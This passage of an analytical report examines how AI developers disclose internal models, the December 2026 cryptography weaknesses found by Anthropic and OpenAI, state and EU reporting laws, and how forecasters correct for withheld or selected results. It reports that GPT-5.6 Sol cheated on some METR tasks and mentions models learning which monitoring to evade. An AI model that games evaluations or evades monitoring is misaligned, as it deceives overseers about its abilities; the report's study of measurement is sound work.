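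| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, and the results of attempts to defeat it | Whether the safeguards work | Attackers, or the model itself, learn what to evade |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, planned responses to bad behavior | Whether anyone would stop a misuse | The company may avoid looking for problems it would have to report |

A single figure from this list could be quite informative. Suppose models propose 10,000 changes a month to the code that trains the next model, and one change in 1,000 contains a serious flaw. If experts review 20% of the changes and catch every flaw in those, they miss about eight flawed changes a month. If they review 95%, they miss about one every two months.

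Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think would bring large benefits with little risk: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards are in place, what share of training changes experts review, and which worrying behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of these models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details.

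Some developers already publish some of this information. Anthropic disclosed that it ran a 24-hour alignment test before most staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, and that staff reported being about four times as productive with it on average. These disclosures show that a company can describe internal use without giving away its methods. But the productivity figure makes the company look good, and outsiders can't check it.

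Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can examine its models. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published statements leave a record that regulators can use if the claims prove false. That seems too optimistic, because a record deters lying only if the truth is likely to come out, and very few people see how a company uses its internal models. Reviews like METR's study of internal models at four companies offer more protection, as long as the companies keep agreeing to them.

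### The December 2026 cryptography findings

The most consequential report of dangerous capabilities in 2026 also concerned unreleased models, and the public has seen almost none of the evidence for it.

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of classified US government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." The agencies had consulted the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call to accelerate the same day.

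None of them named an algorithm, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's published guidance for operators of sensitive systems listed encryption methods to remove, including some that many websites use.

Many readers confused the warning with Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography, published two days earlier. A statement from NIST (2026) on December 3 did little to clear up the confusion. NIST said it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this sentence seems to concern the lattice papers, and that the statement does not clearly address the secret findings.

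Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more direct. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." He said it concerned other algorithms that are already in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. He would not say which algorithms or whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC's public notice pointed organizations to its existing timelines for changing their encryption.

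On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) says the statement confirmed a Financial Times report from two days earlier. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They promised to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

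| Question | Public answer by December 7 |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| When? | "In recent months"; the companies are withholding exact dates |
| Which algorithms are affected? | Not named, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| How much easier is an attack? | Not disclosed |
| How does the attack work? | Not disclosed |
| How much did the models do without human help? | Not disclosed |

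### How people filled the gaps

The lack of detail led to "increasingly dire speculation," according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, including fears that banks were days away from being vulnerable. Some of the guesses came from people with expertise or access. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods of setting up secure connections on the web.

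Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, tried to infer the answer from the official documents. The NSA's guidance treated some algorithms as more urgent to replace than others. The warning also mentioned AI companies but no breakthrough in building quantum computers, so he reasoned that the attack probably ran on ordinary computers. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might be safe for now.

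Other reports fit his conclusion. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. But that source may have known no more than Valsorda, in which case Schneier's account adds no independent evidence. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the standard 2,048-bit form of RSA was intact. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly.

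The effects reached Bitcoin, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove who owns coins, within days. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes a "dramatic decline" in its price after the December 2 announcement. Coins in four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the network's first year, moved to more secure addresses within hours of a US warning, according to a CoinDesk report quoted by Tsai. Google and Mozilla sped up their own switch to new encryption.

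The fall in price is poor evidence about the discovery. Most traders had read the same vague statements as everyone else, and selling makes sense even if the chance of a serious break is small. Secrecy also gave an advantage to anyone who had received a briefing and was willing to trade on it, though no evidence has emerged that anyone did so.

### What government confirmation shows

After the British statement, it is reasonable to believe that cryptography in use today has a new weakness. The agencies would embarrass themselves if it turned out to be nothing, and the NSA is one of the few organizations able to check such a result. Moving a large company's transition to new encryption forward by several years is also better evidence than words, because it is expensive. It is not conclusive, because the threat from quantum computers was already a reason to move, and a presidential order in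 June had called for a faster transition.

The confirmations may not be independent, which makes their number less persuasive. Whitehouse said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that the Americans had learned of it from the companies. He did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the result themselves. Suppose a careful agency would wrongly accept a mistaken result 10% of the time. Two agencies checking independently would both accept it only 1% of the time, but if the second relied on the first, the figure would still be 10%.

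Readers also learn little about a weakness's size from confirmation that it is "valid". Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken when an attack needs less work than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry out the attack. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a million billion steps a second, an attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40 million years and one that needed 2⁷⁰ would take two weeks, yet either would count as a new, valid weakness. The agencies' assurance that there is no immediate threat makes the two-week attack less likely, but it doesn't establish how much work the real attack needs.

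The public knows even less about what the models can do. Neither company has said how many attempts the work took, what it cost, or how much its researchers contributed. A model that found the weakness alone in an afternoon would be much more capable than one that helped a team of specialists for months. If the companies worked separately, two discoveries within months suggest that the result was not a fluke. But readers have only the companies' word that they did, and without dates they can't tell whether a rumor about the first discovery prompted the second. The same question arose over the Navier–Stokes proof. Hash commitments from both companies at the time of discovery would have helped establish later which came first.

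### Secrecy and wider review

There are clear reasons to withhold the method. Attackers can already record encrypted messages and store them until they can read them, and much of the world's software will take years to change. Even naming the algorithm could help an attacker decide where to look. Similar help made a difference in Semgrep's tests, where the models found the FreeBSD flaw far more often when given only the flawed function.

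Secrecy also makes defenders' work harder. A company that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which systems to repair first. If the problem affects only 256-bit curves, as Valsorda thinks, a larger curve might serve as a stopgap. Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will rush the change and break important systems. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. He thinks the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, which sets civilian standards, should speak for the government instead of the NSA.

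He objects to the NSA partly because it has a conflict of interest. The agency both breaks and protects codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that other people don't know about. That gives outsiders more reason to want a second opinion, but it doesn't mean the agency is misleading anyone now. It publicly advises people to abandon the weak algorithms, which it would be unlikely to do if it were protecting a secret method of reading messages.

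The US government may soon increase its control over this research. Two anonymous sources cited in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They also said that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding. OpenAI's Sam Altman defended the government's right to decide "who sees what when." The companies' joint statement, however, cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

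How long secrecy stays useful depends on how soon somebody else finds the weakness. If two American companies found it within months of each other, a foreign laboratory with a similar model might soon find it too. That supports keeping the method secret briefly while people change their systems, but not withholding it from outside experts indefinitely. Outside cryptographers assessed the lattice results in two weeks, so review can be quick. A similar group could examine the secret findings under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the family of algorithms affected and a rough range for the resources an attack would need.

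### What regulators can require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most advanced models. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | European Commission able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026 |
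| Regular reports | Public report with each new model, and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use for the state | Public safety framework, and confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Model report for the EU's AI Office, including how the developer uses the model internally |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
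| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to test the model | None | None | The Commission can demand access and appoint experts |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers employees who work on serious safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel | None of its own, so employees rely on general state law | The EU's general whistleblower rules |

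Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models a developer must disclose. A developer could meet its quarterly reporting duty in California with a short summary, and the law doesn't give the state the power to run the model and check the summary.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. Because the ban also covers misleading statements, it might apply to a developer that publishes a reassuring score and hides a worrying one. It could also apply to a developer that exaggerates a danger to advertise its model, though it would be hard to prove that the developer didn't believe its own warning.

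For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. If an honest report delayed a major launch by a month, the developer would probably lose much more than $1 million, so California's law depends heavily on reputation and on employees willing to report what they know. The law's special protection for such employees covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing serious risks. An engineer on another team who saw a hidden result might have to rely on other laws.

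None of these laws clearly required the companies to tell the public about the cryptographic weaknesses. The incident rules mostly concern harm, theft of a model or loss of control over one, and a weakness that researchers find during testing probably counts as none of these. It could belong in a confidential risk report, which the public would not see.

The FTC, whose cases against false marketing usually concern products on sale, can also demand a developer's records. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety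 probe*. The FTC can subpoena test results that a developer chose not to publish, and executives who testify falsely risk prosecution, but a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC may never publish most of what it receives, so the investigation could correct a company's conduct without letting outsiders check its claims.

### Showing different amounts to different people

Tiered disclosure gives the public a summary, vetted experts the evidence they need to check it, and the government anything too dangerous to share more widely. STREAM and the proposal on internal models both recommend versions of this. Applied to the cryptography findings, it might look like this:

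| Information | Public | Vetted experts | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms affected | The family | Exact list | Exact list |
| Work needed for an attack | A rough range | Full estimate | Full estimate |
| Method of attack | After most systems have changed | Yes, on secure computers | Yes |
| Attempts and human help | A summary | Full records | Full records |
| Date of discovery | A hash commitment at the time, then the date | Yes | Yes |

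The official account of the December findings is missing only the experts' tier. Adding it would give the public little if the experts could publish only a statement that the developer or the NSA approves. They should be free to say that they disagree with the official description, or that they did not see enough to judge it, even when they can't explain why. Someone other than the developer should choose the experts, and the group should include people whose work doesn't depend on the developer or the NSA.

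Vetting also creates a small group of experts with access, and those who fear losing it may keep quiet about a misleading summary. Soghoian describes a similar problem. Rotating the members and publishing their names would reduce the pressure to stay quiet, though being named might also make them targets for spies.

Each restriction needs an end date, or a developer could keep an embarrassing result secret long after the danger has passed. For the cryptographic weaknesses, the reviewers could reconsider whether the method still needs to be secret in the first half of 2027, when the companies expect to finish changing their systems. Hospitals and small firms will take longer, and the reviewers would have to weigh their exposure against the public's interest in checking the claim. A dangerous biological result might have to stay secret much longer, because updating software wouldn't protect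 the public from a pathogen.

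## Forecasting capabilities from incomplete disclosure

Results that developers keep secret are also missing from forecasts. To predict what AI will be able to do in two years, forecasters usually collect past results, fit a trend and extend it. But those results are a selected sample that includes the best scores of released models, some scores of withheld ones, and few failures.

Gaps in the public record can make AI capabilities look weaker or stronger than they are. Unreleased models and academic tests of old models both lead the record to understate current capabilities. Selected successes lead it to overstate them, because the best of many scores is partly luck and the tasks may be unusually easy to check. These errors don't simply cancel, since a developer's newest model can be better at programming than the public knows and less reliable at ordinary office work than its scores suggest.

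### How far the public record lags

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which measures task difficulty by how long a human expert takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

If horizons double every *D* months and the public record is *L* months behind, then:

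true level = visible level × 2^(*L*/*D*)

If public models lag unreleased ones by 3 months and horizons double every 4.7 months, the best unreleased model has a horizon 1.56 times as long as that of the best public model. For example, if the best public model has a horizon of 10 hours, the best unreleased one has a horizon of nearly 16 hours.

| Lag | Doubling every 4.2 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
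|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| 3 months | 1.64 | 1.56 | 1.30 |
| 6 months | 2.69 | 2.42 | 1.68 |
| 12 months | 7.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates as they stood in October 2026:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
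| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its list of models as a complete record of the most capable ones. METR publishes an estimate only after a model is public, and it had none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long.

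METR has since updated its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

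Developers don't regularly publish the date on which their staff began using a model, so forecasters have to infer the lag. METR's study of internal models at four companies gives some evidence. For the month ending March 16, 2026, METR put the best public model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and judged that the companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. At 80% reliability, it estimated 1.5 hours for the public model and 3 to 4 hours for the internal ones. Rearranging the lag formula gives *L* = *D* × log₂(internal level / public level). With METR's doubling time of 129 days, the 50% horizons imply a lag of at least 1.8 months, and the 80% horizons imply 4 to 6 months. These estimates are very uncertain, but a lag of about three months is plausible.

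The formula also treats every doubling as an equal gain, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

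### Old models in academic papers

A forecaster who reads academic papers will often be further behind. *Frontier Lag* used an AI model to sort 112,303 results from a search of a research paper database, and kept 18,574 papers that had tested a named language model on a practical task, such as diagnosing patients or writing code. It then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

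The median gap across the 12,668 papers with usable data was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap was widening by 4.07 points a year.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with analyzable full text gave a test date. For the rest, the researchers generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. The median gap was 3.52 points for the 746 papers with a stated test date and a usable score. It could be larger for the other papers, because people who report their test dates may also be more careful about which model they choose.

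About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, not just the models tested. *Frontier Lag* found no sign that researchers who want to show AI failing choose weak models. Papers with negative conclusions had about the same gap as papers with positive ones. The study didn't rerun any of the tests, so it doesn't show which of the reported failures a newer model would repeat.

A forecaster can avoid much of the error caused by publication lag by recording each result under the tested model's name and release date. For example, a 2026 paper that tested GPT-4o is evidence about a model released in 2024.

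### How few results can move a trend

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyberattack tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over two years, task length would grow 8-fold at the slower rate and 34-fold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

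A single model's result can more than double a growth forecast. Suppose four models, released eight months apart, have horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes. The horizon doubles every 8 months, so the next model should reach 160 minutes. If it reaches 640 instead, a line fitted through all five has a doubling time of 5.7 months, and the growth forecast for the next two years rises from 8-fold to 18-fold.

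AISI checked how much its trend depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, its pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is good evidence that horizons were growing fast, but the range matters for a long forecast. Over two years, horizons would grow 28-fold with a doubling time of 5.0 months and 58-fold with 4.1 months.

The newest results are also the least precise. Only six of AISI's tasks took human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could only set a lower bound on its ability. AISI also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a limit they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

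Changing the tasks can also change a trend. When METR (2026) switched to a larger task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Other choices seem to affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR handles human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But counting the people who failed a task raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the times of people who finished, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

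Whether a forecaster sees a single jump or a faster trend can depend on data from withheld models. METR's assessment of Anthropic estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development) that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but that internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fitted the data quite well if progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast as before. Both readings include some acceleration, so they differ mainly in how much of the recent gain would repeat.

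The answer also depends on whose index the forecaster uses. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend on Epoch's index, while Anthropic has its own version, probably with more internal benchmarks. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic may optimize its models more heavily for those benchmarks, which would inflate its version of the index.

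### Successes that don't carry over

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that software can grade, which are also easier to train models on. Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three of four measures, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In METR's November tests, models did worse at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

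In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model available on September 1, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

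If real work stayed behind by a constant factor of 33, it would trail the benchmark trend by about five doublings, or 21 months at METR's rate. Naam thinks that is too optimistic because the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

The comparison has weaknesses. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons instead of using direct measurements, and staff may ask for things that nobody could do, which would shorten the internal figures. But METR similarly warns that its own test tasks are tidier than most paid work. Benchmark trends are therefore a reasonable basis for forecasting AI performance on software tasks with clear tests, but a poor one for predicting when AI will replace a research team.

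### Bounds for missing results

A forecaster can handle missing results by calculating the lowest and highest values they allow. Suppose a developer runs a model on 200 long tasks but reports only 120 of them, with 90 successes, for a published success rate of 75%.

- If the model failed all 80 unreported tasks, it succeeded on 90 of 200, or 45%.
- If it completed all 80, it succeeded on 170 of 200, or 85%.

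The range is always as wide as the share of missing results, here 40 percentage points. Narrowing it takes an assumption or more data. If the forecaster assumes that the success rate on the omitted tasks was no higher than on the published ones, the upper bound falls to 75%. If an auditor picks 20 of the missing tasks at random and finds 5 successes, the best estimate for all 200 tasks is 55%, with a range of about 48% to 65%, less than half as wide as before.

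METR faced a real case of this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports three estimates of its 50% horizon:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Horizon | Doubling time since Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5.8 months |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 1.8 months |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Under 1.2 months |

The last column compares each estimate with the 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, which came out seven months before METR's report. METR did not consider any of the three horizons robust.

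The estimates are not equally plausible, though. The 270-hour estimate counts cheating as success, which makes it far too high, because cheating doesn't show that a model can do a task. The 11.3-hour estimate counts cheating as failure, so it may be too low, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating. The 71-hour estimate leaves out the runs with cheating, which assumes that the model would otherwise have done as well on them as on similar runs where it didn't cheat. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, this estimate is also too high.

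### Modeling what developers withhold

Bounds are often too wide to be useful. A selection model gives a single estimate by describing both the results and the developer's decision to publish them.

Suppose developers' scores on a benchmark follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the published scores average 58. If developers published everything, the true average is also 58. If they published only the best half, the true average is 50, because the top half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average. If they published only the best tenth, the true average is about 40.

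A forecaster can't tell from the average published score how much developers left out. The distribution of published scores may help, since a bell curve missing its lower half looks lopsided, but only if all the scores together would have formed a bell curve. An estimate is more trustworthy when something changes whether developers publish but not how good their models are, such as a new law requiring some developers to report every score. A forecaster could compare those developers' scores before and after the law took effect to estimate how much they had been leaving out.

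Selection models are harder to use for withheld AI systems, because a developer may withhold a system for being too weak to sell or too dangerous to release. In the second case, a selection model based on the assumption that only weak results go missing would correct the trend in the wrong direction.

### Weighting and dating a claim

Forecasters don't have to either accept a claim or ignore it. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate of the longest time horizon is 12 hours, and a developer announces a withheld model with a horizon of 48. The forecaster can give the claim a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and calculate:

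new estimate = 12 × (48/12)^*w*

| How the claim was checked | Illustrative weight | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement only | 0.25 | 17 hours |
| Outsiders tested a different checkpoint | 0.5 | 24 hours |
| Outsiders tested the same model and read the transcripts | 0.9 | 42 hours |

A developer's past claims can replace these invented weights. If outsiders have usually measured twofold gains where the developer announced fourfold ones, its next claim should get a weight of 0.5, because the measured gain was one doubling and the announced gain was two. The weight should also depend on the kind of claim. Scores on popular public benchmarks like GPQA held up in Epoch's checks, so they should get more weight than claims about a private test.

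A single number can misrepresent what the forecaster thinks. If the developer is either right or badly wrong, the true horizon is probably near 12 hours or near 48, and unlikely to be near 24. Someone preparing defenses against cyberattacks needs to know the chance that it is near 48.

A forecast depends on when a model had a capability, as well as on the size of the claim. On November 5, 2026, METR published a review of the risks from models that Anthropic had on July 15. A forecaster who used the review's date would place those models 113 days too late. At METR's doubling time, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 in that period.

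If developers announce every model three months after it first exists, the trend has the right slope but the wrong level. A changing delay distorts the slope too. Suppose horizons double five times between two announcements 24 months apart, which looks like a doubling every 4.8 months. If the developer announced the older model after one month and the newer one after four, the models were 21 months apart, and the doubling time was 4.2 months.

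### Whether to wait for verification

Newport would discount AI companies' claims until someone verifies them, but Mowshowitz thinks people who do this learn things late. When METR's findings about Anthropic surprised many forecasters, Mowshowitz replied that people inside the companies had been saying the same thing for some time.

The size of the error from each approach depends on how fast the field is moving. If abilities double every 4.7 months, a forecaster who waits three months for verification and doesn't adjust for the delay will underestimate them by a factor of 1.56. Believing the claim immediately produces a smaller error only if the developer exaggerated by less than that factor.

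Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and by March 5 Cotra considered the prediction much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra had started from measurements of public models, the best of which then had a horizon of about five hours. Later tests showed that people who dismissed Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in April had also underestimated its ability to write exploits.

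By contrast, OpenAI's first FrontierMath score for o3 was more than twice what the released version scored in Epoch's test. Forecasts based on expected improvements in training have also been too high. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly compelling reasons to expect very fast progress that year, perhaps an 8-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5 had reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours the following February, by METR's central estimate.

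The same forecaster later erred in the opposite direction. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a range starting at about 1.3.

These cases don't settle the argument. Cotra and Greenblatt were mostly extending trends rather than deciding whether to believe an announcement. METR's finding only partly fits the rule of waiting for verification, because outsiders checked the evidence but readers can't see most of it. The companies whose warnings Mowshowitz wants people to take seriously can benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

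Waiting for verification does less harm to a forecast if the forecaster extends the verified trend to the present. This corrects for an ordinary delay, so an unverified claim matters mainly when it is far above the trend, as with Mythos Preview. In that case, the forecaster can publish two forecasts, one using only verified results and one that also gives some weight to the claim. Readers can see how much the forecast depends on the developer's claim, and later measurements will show which forecast was closer.
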